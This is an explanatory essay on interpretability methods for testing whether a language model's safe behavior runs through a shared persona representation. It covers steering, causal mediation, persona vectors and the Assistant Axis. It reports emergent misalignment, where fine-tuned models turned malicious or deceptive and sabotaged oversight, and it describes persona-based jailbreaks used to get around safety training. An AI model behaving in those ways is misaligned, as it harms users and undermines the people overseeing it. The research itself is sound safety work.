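# How to test whether a language model's safe behavior runs through a general persona representation

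## What it means to say that a persona produces safe behavior

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text in a large collection of documents (pre-training) and then on dialogues, so that it answers users helpfully and safely (post-training). Safe behavior includes refusing to help with a crime, answering truthfully, and accepting correction from the people in charge of the model. A chat model may behave this way because it has learned to play a character, a conscientious assistant, and does what that character would do. Or post-training may have given it several unrelated habits that happen to be consistent with one another. Ordinary behavioral tests cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers examine the model's internal computations.

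### Directions inside a model

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads from that vector and writes its own result back by adding to it, as the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of transformers, describes. The running vector is the residual stream, and the values it takes on a given input are activations. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, a study of how models represent true and false statements, write the update at layer $l$ and token position $i$ as

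$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, transforms the vector at its own position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add to the vector, what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

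A direction is a unit vector $\hat{r}$ in this space. Its strength in a state $x$ is the projection $\hat{r}^\top x$, a single number. The strength of some directions tracks a property that people can name, such as whether a statement is true.

The commonest way to find one is to subtract averages. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) contains a typical recipe, for altruism in the 28-layer model Qwen 2.5-7B. The experimenters collect pairs of responses, one altruistic and one not, and average the activations over the tokens of each response. A second language model rates every response from 0 to 100 for altruism, and only pairs with one score of at least 50 and one below 50 stay in the set $S$. At each layer the trait vector is then

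$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \big(P_i^{(l)} - N_i^{(l)}\big),$$

where $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the averaged activations of the altruistic and the non-altruistic response. Dividing $r$ by its length gives the direction $\hat{r}$.

The subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, wanted or not. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, faced this problem when looking for a direction behind caving, where a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. If models cave mostly on hard questions, a plain difference of means will point partly from "easy" to "hard". So they compared caving with holding firm only within questions that had produced both outcomes, and they scored each direction on questions not used to build it.

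With a direction in hand, an experimenter can change it while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations, and ablation removes the component along it:

$$\text{steering: } x' = x + \alpha r, \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x.$$

The ablation formula subtracts the projection multiplied by the direction, so $\hat{r}^\top x'$ is zero. Experimenters usually repeat the removal at every layer and every token, since otherwise a later layer could add the component back. Steering tests whether more of a direction is enough to produce a behavior, while ablation tests whether the behavior depends on that direction.

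Intervening on a direction inside a model can change nearly all of its answers without showing what the direction represents. Yu and colleagues asked five models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple factual claims, and intervening on a single direction switched between 98.6% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model. This shows that the direction affects the output. But a direction that merely favored the word "Yes" would have produced the same figures, because "Yes" was the right answer to every true statement. The same question about what a direction represents arises in every experiment on personas.

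Effects on less artificial behavior tend to be smaller. When Aamir and Bin Adil ablated their direction in Qwen2.5-7B, the rate at which the model reversed a correct answer fell by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). In a smaller model, ablating a direction that had failed their validation test reduced the rate by 2.1 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The interval for that reduction also contains 4.8, so the two effects could be the same size.

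A cleaner safeguard is a matched control, which repeats the intervention with a random or irrelevant direction of equal size. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) did this for a response pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Adding the extracted direction raised the pattern from 0% to 86% of cases, and ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same norm had no effect.

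### The Assistant as a character

A system that predicts text well has to predict what the people in the text will do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI developer Anthropic, illustrates this with a short story. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model must keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Models learn to simulate characters in this way. A persona is a character with consistent traits that a language model can represent and speak as.

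One of these characters is the Assistant, the helpful character that a chat model plays by default. Even before post-training, a model will give rough help if it has to write the Assistant's next line in what looks like a transcript between a user and an "Assistant". Post-training changes what the model writes for the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues claim that post-training refines this character and leaves the basic arrangement as it was. The formal statement in *The persona selection model* has four parts. Pre-training teaches the model a probability distribution over personas, and with it a range of hypotheses about the Assistant: it may be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training examples then act as evidence, so that when developers train the model to answer input $x$ with output $y$, hypotheses on which the Assistant would say $y$ gain weight and the others lose it. In the notation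 of Bayes' rule, for a hypothesis $h$ about the Assistant,

$$p(h \mid x, y) \propto p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h).$$

Fine-tuning still leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, so the text of a conversation can shift which one appears. The Assistant's behavior is a major factor in how the finished product behaves. The formula is an idealization, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't quite support the strict reading, in which fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses. They also don't claim that the Assistant is one coherent character across all contexts, so someone could accept their whole account and still doubt that the same character produces a refusal in one conversation and an honest answer in another.

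If the Assistant is a character among others, it should have a place among them in the activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, went looking for it in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost to hive, and answer the same 240 questions under five different instructions per role, which makes 1,200 responses for every role. A second model judged whether each response fully took on the role. Averaging the activations of the responses that did gave one vector $v_k$ per role. The researchers also collected 1,200 answers from each model as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis at layer $l$ is the difference

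$$a^{(l)} = \bar{x}^{(l)}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k \in R} v_k^{(l)},$$

where $R$ is the set of fully role-playing vectors.

This is a difference of means again, so the axis contains whatever separates the default from the average of the other characters, including tone of voice and whether the speaker claims to be an AI. The axis isn't constructed using any measure of safety, so separate experiments are needed to find out how steering along it affects safe behavior. Lu and colleagues checked that the axis is a prominent feature of the space and not an artifact of the subtraction. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the lines along which a set of vectors varies most, to the role vectors alone. The leading component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis at the middle layer of every model (1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation), and the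 default Assistant lay almost at the extreme end of that component.

The pre-trained version of Gemma had nearly the same components as the post-trained version. These components came from feeding the pre-trained model responses that the post-trained one had written, so the result is evidence of how the pre-trained model tells characters apart, but it doesn't show how the model would play them.

### Emergent misalignment

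An experiment on code made a common cause plausible. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, which means training finished models further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python programs with answers that contained security holes. The models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful replies to general questions unrelated to programming. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it did not appear when the training data held secure code, or insecure code with a stated educational purpose. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behavior that follows narrow bad training.

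Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and found that the effect was not limited to code. They generated questions in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They gave each model 44 unrelated prompts and counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of incorrect answers produced misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The original model suggested freelance work, while the model fine-tuned on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

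Bad car advice and bank robbery have no topic or skill in common, but the same sort of person might do both. On the persona account, the training examples are evidence that the Assistant is that sort of person. Other results fit this account. Wang and colleagues still found broad misalignment when they replaced worked examples with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a numerical reward for each answer. These rewards carry far too little information to specify a villainous character, which suggests that the model already had one to draw on. They also found a direction whose strength rose in the misaligned models, and in pre-training documents it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. OpenAI reports that 120 examples of secure code brought a model trained on insecure code back to 0% misalignment.

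How much this supports the persona account is disputed. In the LessWrong comments on *The persona selection model*, a reader objected that the theory would have fitted the opposite result equally well, because most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed benign would also have seemed to confirm it. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples insert holes for no apparent reason, which careless programmers don't do, and that emergent misalignment had moved him and others towards a view they had previously doubted. The reader conceded that a related experiment is harder to explain away, in which models that learned to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as though it were the 19th century. The reader's request for predictions made in advance still seems fair.

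The generalization can also be partial. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on real coding tasks that it had solved by cheating, they saw more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. If one persona governed all of the model's behavior, this partial shift would need an explanation. Even a broad shift does not prove a single cause, since fine-tuning changes many parameters at once and could disturb several separate mechanisms.

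### How much the character accounts for

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant persona explains all of a chat model's behavior, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the model is like a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, and has its own goals behind the mask of the Assistant. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no goals of its own. Between them is the "router" view, in which post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing which persona speaks.

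The less dramatic possibilities matter most for safe behavior. Even on the operating-system view, post-training might add something like a content filter on everything the model writes. Refusals would then come from the filter, whatever the Assistant was like. Marks and colleagues also imagine a model that learns to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. A user would see the same answer whether the model was playing a knowledgeable character who lies or had switched, for that one topic, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who is therefore sincere.

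Some observations count against a purely persona-based reading. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the opening of a document of weapon-making instructions, with no dialogue or Assistant in it, it always changed the subject. Traits of the Assistant may carry over into everything the model writes, or the avoidance may never have depended on the Assistant. The few internal features that exist only after post-training (under 1% in one study) often relate to refusal and to handling false information, which are among the behaviors a shared persona is supposed to explain. In *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic is confident that the persona account captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete or will hold as post-training grows.

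Suppose a chat model refuses every harmful request in a large test set, answers every question honestly, and yields whenever its developers correct it. All three behaviors might depend on one representation of the Assistant as a conscientious character, which we call the shared-persona structure. Or the model might have separate mechanisms: a detector for dangerous topics that triggers refusals, a habit of reporting what it has stored as true, and a habit of yielding to anything that looks like a correction. These would be connected only because its developers rewarded them all, but they can be correlated closely enough to look like a single mechanism.

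A model whose safe behavior comes from a shared persona and a model with a separate mechanism for each behavior could give identical test results and differ only in untested situations. With a shared persona, a conversation that drew the model out of character should weaken refusal, honesty and deference together, so evidence about any one of them is also evidence about the others. With separate mechanisms, an oddly phrased request could get past the topic detector that triggers refusal while honesty stayed intact, and even a thousand honest answers would not reveal that weakness.

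## Mediation, and the structures that imitate it

To claim that a persona produces safe behavior is to claim that a conversation's context sets the strength of a persona representation, which in turn affects what the model writes. Statisticians call a variable in the middle of such a causal path a mediator, and they have exact definitions of how much of an effect passes through it.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

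The usual example of mediation comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001. A drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin.

Let $X$ be the cause, which changes from a baseline $x^*$ (no drug) to $x$ (drug). Let $Z$ be the mediator, the amount of aspirin a patient takes, and $Y$ the outcome, recovery. Write $Z_x$ for the aspirin that a patient would take under $X = x$, and $Y_{x,z}$ for the patient's recovery under $X = x$ if someone fixed the aspirin at $z$. The total effect (TE), the natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) are then averages over all patients:

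$$\mathrm{TE} = E[Y_x - Y_{x^*}], \qquad \mathrm{NDE} = E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}], \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}].$$

An ordinary drug trial measures the total effect. For the direct effect, patients get the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, they get no drug but take as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

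A drug's direct and indirect effects on human patients are hard to measure because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug. Language models don't have this problem, because an experimenter can run a model on two inputs that differ in one word, keep everything else identical, and copy an internal value from one run into the other.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They report the total effect of the replacement as the change in the ratio divided by its starting value, which is about 92.6.

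To find the indirect effect through one neuron (a single number in a layer's vector), they ran the sentence about the nurse with that neuron set to its value from the sentence about the man. To find the direct effect, they ran the sentence about the man with the neuron held at its value from the sentence about the nurse. The same procedure works for any part of a model's state, including the projection onto a persona direction.

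Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. One of his hypothetical patients takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only together with aspirin, so the total effect of treatment is a full recovery. With the drug but no aspirin he stays ill, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin does nothing on its own, the indirect effect is also zero. Refusals could easily work like this. A model might refuse only when it is playing a conscientious character and has also recognized the request as dangerous, in which case inducing either condition alone would not produce a refusal.

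### Four conditions for a persona

For a general persona representation to mediate safe behavior, four things have to be true:

1. The representation exists. Some direction, or small group of directions, tracks which character the model is playing, including on inputs that researchers did not use to find it.
2. It carries ordinary safe behavior. In normal use, part of the reason why the model refuses or tells the truth is the value that this representation takes.
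3. It does this for many behaviors. The same representation contributes to refusal, honesty and the acceptance of correction.
4. Its content is a persona. It stands for a character with consistent traits, and not for something narrower such as danger or politeness.

The four conditions need separate evidence. Researchers often look for a representation with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. But as Vig and colleagues point out, probes only measure correlation, and a model can hold information that it never uses. A successful probe therefore supports the first condition but not the second.

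Marks and colleagues claim that persona representations mediate behavior. They cite researchers who found internal features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features are active on text by people who show those traits, and adding them to the model's activations produced the same traits in the Assistant. This shows that the features exist and can change behavior. Their other main evidence, emergent misalignment, concerns how a model goes wrong, and it could occur even if ordinary refusals used no persona feature.

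Mediation also depends on which cause the experimenter varies, and the obvious choice, the request, can hide the persona's role. Suppose $X$ is the request, harmless in one run and harmful in the other. A conscientious assistant is presumably just as conscientious when someone asks for a soup recipe, so the persona representation may have the same value in both runs. Then $Z_x = Z_{x^*}$, and the indirect effect through the persona is exactly zero, even if the model would not refuse without it. The experimenter would wrongly attribute the whole effect to harm recognition, which does change between the runs.

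A fairer test keeps the harmful request fixed and varies the character. The model could receive the request in its default role and in a conversation that has drawn it into another role. If it refuses less often in the other role, the experimenter can ask how much of the difference passes through the persona representation.

### Disrupting a behavior and carrying it

A lecture ends at eleven because the lecturer looks at the clock on the wall. A fire alarm would also end it, and more reliably. But emptying the room with the alarm during a hundred lectures would not show that lectures normally end because of alarms. Setting the clock ten minutes slow would make the lecture overrun, while disconnecting the alarm would make no difference on an ordinary day.

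Directions in a model raise the same problem. A direction can disrupt a behavior if forcing some value $z$ on it changes the behavior, so that $Y_{x,z} \neq Y_x$. It carries the behavior if ordinary changes of context alter the behavior by altering the direction's value. Testing this requires a value the model itself produces in another context $x^*$, and $Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}$ has to differ from $Y_x$. Disruption is much easier to show, because a hard enough push along any of many directions will garble the model's output and so stop it from refusing.

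Pearl distinguishes a natural effect, measured while each patient takes as much aspirin as he would have taken anyway, from a controlled effect, measured while every patient takes the same prescribed dose. Ablating a persona direction is like prescribing a dose of zero to everyone. If the direction never has zero strength in real conversations, ablation puts the model in a state that no real conversation would produce, and the resulting change in behavior is hard to interpret. Copying in the direction's value from another natural run avoids this particular difficulty.

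But copying has its own trap, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, worked out mathematically. Take two prompts, A and B, whose activations have projections $p_A$ and $p_B$ on a direction $v$. Patching replaces B's projection with A's:

$$x_B' = x_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v.$$

Now let $v$ be an equal mixture of two perpendicular unit directions, $v = (v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}})/\sqrt{2}$. The disconnected direction $v_{\text{disc}}$ has different values on the two prompts, but no later part of the network reads it. The dormant direction $v_{\text{dorm}}$ can change the output, but it has the same value on both prompts. If the prompts differ by $\delta$ along the disconnected direction, then $p_A - p_B = \delta/\sqrt{2}$, and the patch adds

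$$\frac{\delta}{2}\,\big(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}}\big).$$

The dormant direction therefore shifts by $\delta/2$, which neither prompt would have caused, and the output changes. The half of $v$ that can change the output is not the half that correlates with the difference between the prompts, but an experimenter would conclude that $v$ carries that difference.

Makelov and colleagues found this in real models on two tasks: identifying which person in a sentence receives an object, and recalling facts. Their examples come from inside MLP layers, and they argue that patching the residual stream, where most persona research is done, is less prone to the problem. Other researchers dispute that the pathway is dormant.

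In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing a learned direction's effect with the effect of copying the entire state from one run into another. The copy involves no learned direction, so its effect is what the network itself transmits at that point. Some published directions have larger effects than the copy. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a task about whether a movie review is positive, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. This can happen because the rest of the state pushes the answer the other way. The search method's training objective had rewarded larger effects, and most of the excess disappeared when they changed the objective to target the effect the network actually produces.

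Persona directions mostly come from differences of means, so they aren't trained to have a large effect. Steering can still produce an unnaturally large effect, because the experimenter chooses the multiplier $\alpha$ and can make it larger than anything the model would produce by itself. A large effect from steering is therefore weaker evidence for the second condition than a modest effect from naturally occurring values.

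### Partial and multiple mediators

A persona can mediate refusal to a greater or lesser degree, and there is more than one way to measure that degree. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, distinguishes two measures. The total effect minus the natural direct effect, $\mathrm{TE} - \mathrm{NDE}$, is the part of the effect that would vanish if the mediator could not respond. The natural indirect effect, $\mathrm{NIE}$, is the part that the mediator produces by itself. The two are equal when the mediator and the direct path don't interact, but otherwise they can differ widely.

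Suppose a model refuses a set of harmful requests 90% of the time in its default role and 20% of the time after a conversation has drawn it into another role. The total effect of the role change on refusal is then 70 percentage points.

- In the default role, but with the persona direction held at the value it has in the other role, the model refuses 50% of the time. The direct effect is 30 points, so 40 of the 70 points are owed to the persona direction.
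- In the other role, but with the persona direction set to its default value, the model refuses 35% of the time. The indirect effect is 15 points.

One experimenter could correctly report that the persona accounts for more than half of the effect, and another that it accounts for about a fifth, because the persona direction has a larger effect when the rest of the context is in place. Any published percentage for a persona's share of a behavior therefore needs to be reported with the procedure used to measure it. The share can also vary between behaviors. For example, a persona might account for most of a model's honesty but little of its refusal.

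The part of an effect that does not pass through one mediator may pass through others. Vig and colleagues studied how GPT-2 matches pronouns to the people they refer to by intervening on its attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention step. The small version of the model has 144 heads, and changing only 10 of them had as large an effect as changing all of them. The heads worked almost independently, since the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of the effect of changing them all together, for every size of the model.

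Neurons behaved very differently. In the same small model, the separate indirect effects of the neurons added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. A researcher who tested them one at a time would have concluded that neurons hardly matter. A researcher could make the same mistake with persona representations if a character is spread over many directions that affect behavior only in combination.

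Backup components can also hide a mediator. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier findings that normally inactive components can take over when an experimenter changes the component that usually performs a function. If removing a persona direction leaves refusals intact, perhaps refusals never ran through that direction, or perhaps a backup took over. Both explanations predict the same ablation result, but they differ on whether refusals run through the direction in normal operation.

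Researchers also have to decide what counts as one mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of interpretability research, groups studies by the type of unit that researchers intervene on, and recommends choosing the type to suit the study's goal. Marks and colleagues cite a finding that a direction for "evil" breaks down into smaller features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. The direction can therefore count as one mediator or several, depending on the level of detail. The finding doesn't show whether the smaller features belong together because they describe one sort of character. They might instead form a composite direction, a sum of unrelated parts that changes all of their behaviors together.

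### Four structures that produce correlated behavior

Suppose that a model's refusals, honesty and acceptance of correction rise and fall together. At least four arrangements inside the model would explain this.

One of the four arrangements is the shared persona, in which a single conscientious character produces all three behaviors. Only this arrangement meets all the conditions above.

Recognizing harm could produce the same safe behaviors without any persona. An internal signal that rises whenever somebody could get hurt might lead the model to refuse a request for a weapon, correct a false belief about medicine, and back down when its developers tell it that it has made a dangerous mistake. Ordinary safe behavior would run through this signal, and it would serve several behaviors at once, so it would differ from a general persona representation only in what it represents. Because both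 arrangements have a single common cause, researchers need different experiments to tell whether that cause represents a persona or harm.

In the third arrangement, separate computations pass through one common gate, such as the content filter that Marks and colleagues describe. A more general gate might hold back whatever reply the user's text most strongly invites. This would produce a refusal when the user asks for something dangerous, an honest answer when the user is seeking agreement, and an apology when the user points out an error and the text invites a defense. Three unrelated detectors could trigger the gate, and disabling it would still damage all three behaviors.

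A simple filter on finished text does not easily explain one of Marks and colleagues' experiments. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant that the model would get a probability puzzle, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations of the setup, it favored the outcome that led to its preferred task, whereas the pre-trained model behind it usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Neither word is harmful, so a filter that checked only the words would have no reason to favor one. It would have to react to where the conversation was heading. Marks and colleagues suggest instead that the Assistant's traits carry over, or that the model as a whole has acquired preferences.

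Finally, the model might have separate mechanisms that its developers trained together. A school that teaches both swimming and Latin well will produce pupils who are good at both, so the two skills will be correlated across schools, but a pupil who can't swim because of a broken arm can still read Latin. Likewise, models that have had more or better safety training may do better on every safety measure simply because the training included examples of each behavior. Comparing many models, or many stages in the training of one model, would show a strong correlation between safe behaviors even if no internal part served two of them.

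All four arrangements predict correlations across models, so these correlations can't tell the arrangements apart. Correlations within one model, from one context to the next, are somewhat more informative, because separate mechanisms that were trained together have less reason to fail at the same moment, though the same unusual context could still disrupt each of them. A cross-behavior effect, in which an intervention derived from one behavior changes another, is better evidence still, but damage to a persona, a harm signal or a common gate could each cause one.

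Real models may well mix these arrangements. For example, a persona could produce most of a model's honest behavior while a separate detector handles requests about weapons and a gate catches what both miss.

### A toy model of three safe behaviors

A small piece of linear algebra makes the contrast between a shared persona and separate mechanisms concrete. Let the model's internal state be a vector $x$, and let it have three safe behaviors: refusal, honesty and accepting correction. Each behavior $i$ has a readout vector $r_i$, which determines how the state affects that behavior. The behavior's score is the projection of the state onto the readout,

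$$s_i = r_i^\top x, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3,$$

where 1 means fully safe behavior and 0 means none.

In the shared design, all three readouts are the same unit vector $p$, and the state is $p$ itself:

$$r_1 = r_2 = r_3 = p, \qquad x = p, \qquad s_i = p^\top p = 1.$$

In the separate design, the readouts are three unit vectors at right angles to one another, $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and the state is their sum:

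$$r_i = e_i, \qquad x = e_1 + e_2 + e_3, \qquad s_i = e_i^\top (e_1 + e_2 + e_3) = 1.$$

The last step holds because the dot product of two different $e$ vectors is zero, which leaves only the matching term. With three coordinates, the shared state could be $(1, 0, 0)$, with every readout using the first coordinate. The separate state would be $(1, 1, 1)$, with each readout using a different coordinate.

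Every score is 1 in both designs, but any two readouts have a cosine similarity of 1 in the shared design and 0 in the separate design.

The toy model is linear, so it has none of the interactions that made the drug and the aspirin hard to separate. It also has no gate or backups. The algebra would be the same whether $p$ stood for a conscientious character or for the recognition of harm. In a real network, experimenters don't know the readout vectors in advance and have to infer them from how the behaviors change when they steer or ablate the state.

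## One direction that steers many behaviors

If a single persona representation produces refusal, honesty and the acceptance of correction, then strengthening or weakening it should do the same to all three. To test this, an experimenter steers the model along one direction and then against it, scoring several behaviors each time. The direction passes if all the behaviors shift as they would under a change of character, at steering strengths where the model can still write sensible text.

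If a model's honesty and refusals have separate mechanisms, it seems that steering the model to be more honest shouldn't affect its refusals, so the model should fail the test. Researchers have found directions in several models that pass some version of the test, but a model with separate mechanisms can pass it too.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find directions for character traits. Given a trait's name and a short description, the software writes prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, then takes the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of responses. The researchers used it on Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, mainly for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Steering with the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination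 vector made them invent facts.

The vectors also track traits without steering. When the researchers gave the models instructions that encouraged or discouraged a trait to different degrees, the vector's strength before the answer began predicted how much of the trait the answer would show.

But each of these demonstrations tests a vector only on the trait it was extracted from. They show that traits have directions, and leave open whether one direction governs several traits. In a training experiment that comes closer to answering this, a model fine-tuned on math problems with mistaken answers became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination at once. A shift in one underlying character would explain this, but so would three separate shifts caused by the same training data.

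Anthropic could reverse the changes by steering against the vectors after training, but this somewhat reduced the model's general ability. Adding a trait's vector during training worked better, because the training data then pushed the model less towards the trait and the model lost little or no ability.

### A latent in GPT-4o

Persona vectors require the experimenter to name the trait in advance. Wang and colleagues wanted to find out what fine-tuning on bad advice had changed inside GPT-4o without guessing first, so they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

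$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and the activity $a_j(x)$ is zero for almost every $j$ on any input. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Because so few latents are active at once, people can often work out what a latent represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

Wang and colleagues' autoencoder had 2.1 million latents. They measured how active each was on their 44 test prompts before and after the fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity increased most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, adjusting the strength for each latent so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and selected the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

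Latent 10, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, was the most effective. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the models that had become misaligned made them less so. The test prompts cover subjects as different as health, money and political power, so this one direction could raise or lower misbehavior on many topics. That comes close to meeting the criterion.

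Wang and colleagues also scored separate kinds of misbehavior on a wider set of prompts, and these results give less support to the idea of a single cause. Steering with latent 10 increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors. Steering with a different latent, which is active on sarcasm and satire, did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own pattern of misbehavior, and none of these patterns matched the effect of any single latent. A direction can therefore raise an overall misalignment score without increasing factual errors.

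### Steering and capping along the Assistant Axis

Both of these projects looked for bad traits, but Lu and colleagues started from the good character. They steered three models along the Assistant Axis, which is the difference between a model's default state and the average of its other roles.

They tested whether this steering affects which character the model identifies as. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually play while still identifying themselves as an AI. Steering away from the Assistant made the models stop identifying as an AI. When Qwen played a debugger and they asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen", but under steering it introduced itself as a human software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

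They also tested harmful behavior with persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by telling it to play a character who would comply. Across the three models, the jailbreaks produced harmful responses in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received only the harmful question. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the rate significantly. The models seldom refused outright, and mostly redirected the conversation to a harmless answer. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate slightly, though it had little room to rise.

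Steering adds the same amount in every situation, whether or not the model has left its default role. Lu and colleagues therefore designed a conditional version called activation capping. If $v$ is the axis as a unit vector and $\tau$ is a threshold, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 5. A state with a projection of 7 gives $\min(2, 0) = 0$, so nothing changes. A state with a projection of 3 gives $\min(-2, 0) = -2$, so the rule adds $2v$ and brings the projection up to 5. The rule thus keeps the projection from falling below $\tau$. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections they recorded while the models played various roles and answered as themselves. That is about the average projection for the default Assistant. They applied the rule at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

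Capping reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in both models. It did not lower the models' overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These results come from the best settings found in a search that used the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

The result resembles a mediation experiment in which the context (the jailbreak) changes but the cap keeps the mediator (the axis) near its baseline value. On that reading, the axis accounts for somewhat more than half of the harmful responses. A 60% cut would still leave harmful response rates of roughly 26% to 35%, several times higher than without a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks must also work through something that the cap doesn't control.

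Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in natural variation along the axis. They had models play 275 roles for one turn and then asked harmful questions in the next. The further a model was from the Assistant in the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful response in the second, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance alone did not determine whether a response was harmful. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful responses.

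The scored steering tests covered role-playing and harmful compliance but not honesty or acceptance of correction, so the axis has passed only part of the test for a general persona representation.

### How separate mechanisms pass

In the toy model with separate mechanisms, the safe state is $x = e_1 + e_2 + e_3$, and refusal, honesty and the acceptance of correction each read their own coordinate. Suppose an experimenter compares this state with a reckless one in which all three scores are zero. The difference of means is $e_1 + e_2 + e_3$, which has length $\sqrt{3}$, so the extracted direction is

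$$c = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + e_3}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

Steering along it with strength $\alpha$ gives, for every behavior $i$,

$$s_i = e_i^\top (x + \alpha c) = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

All three scores rise equally. In the shared design, the extracted direction is $p$ and every score rises to $1 + \alpha$. The slopes differ between the two designs, but they can't tell the designs apart in practice because nobody knows the scale of a real model's readouts. If the separate design had readouts $\sqrt{3}$ times as long and a state $1/\sqrt{3}$ as long, the two designs would give identical scores at every strength.

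The vector $c$ is a composite direction that exists only because the experimenter's examples differed in three ways at once. No part of the model uses it as a unit. Such examples are hard to avoid, because a conscientious character and a reckless one differ in honesty, caution, politeness and much else. The Assistant Axis has the same weakness.

### Different vectors with the same effect

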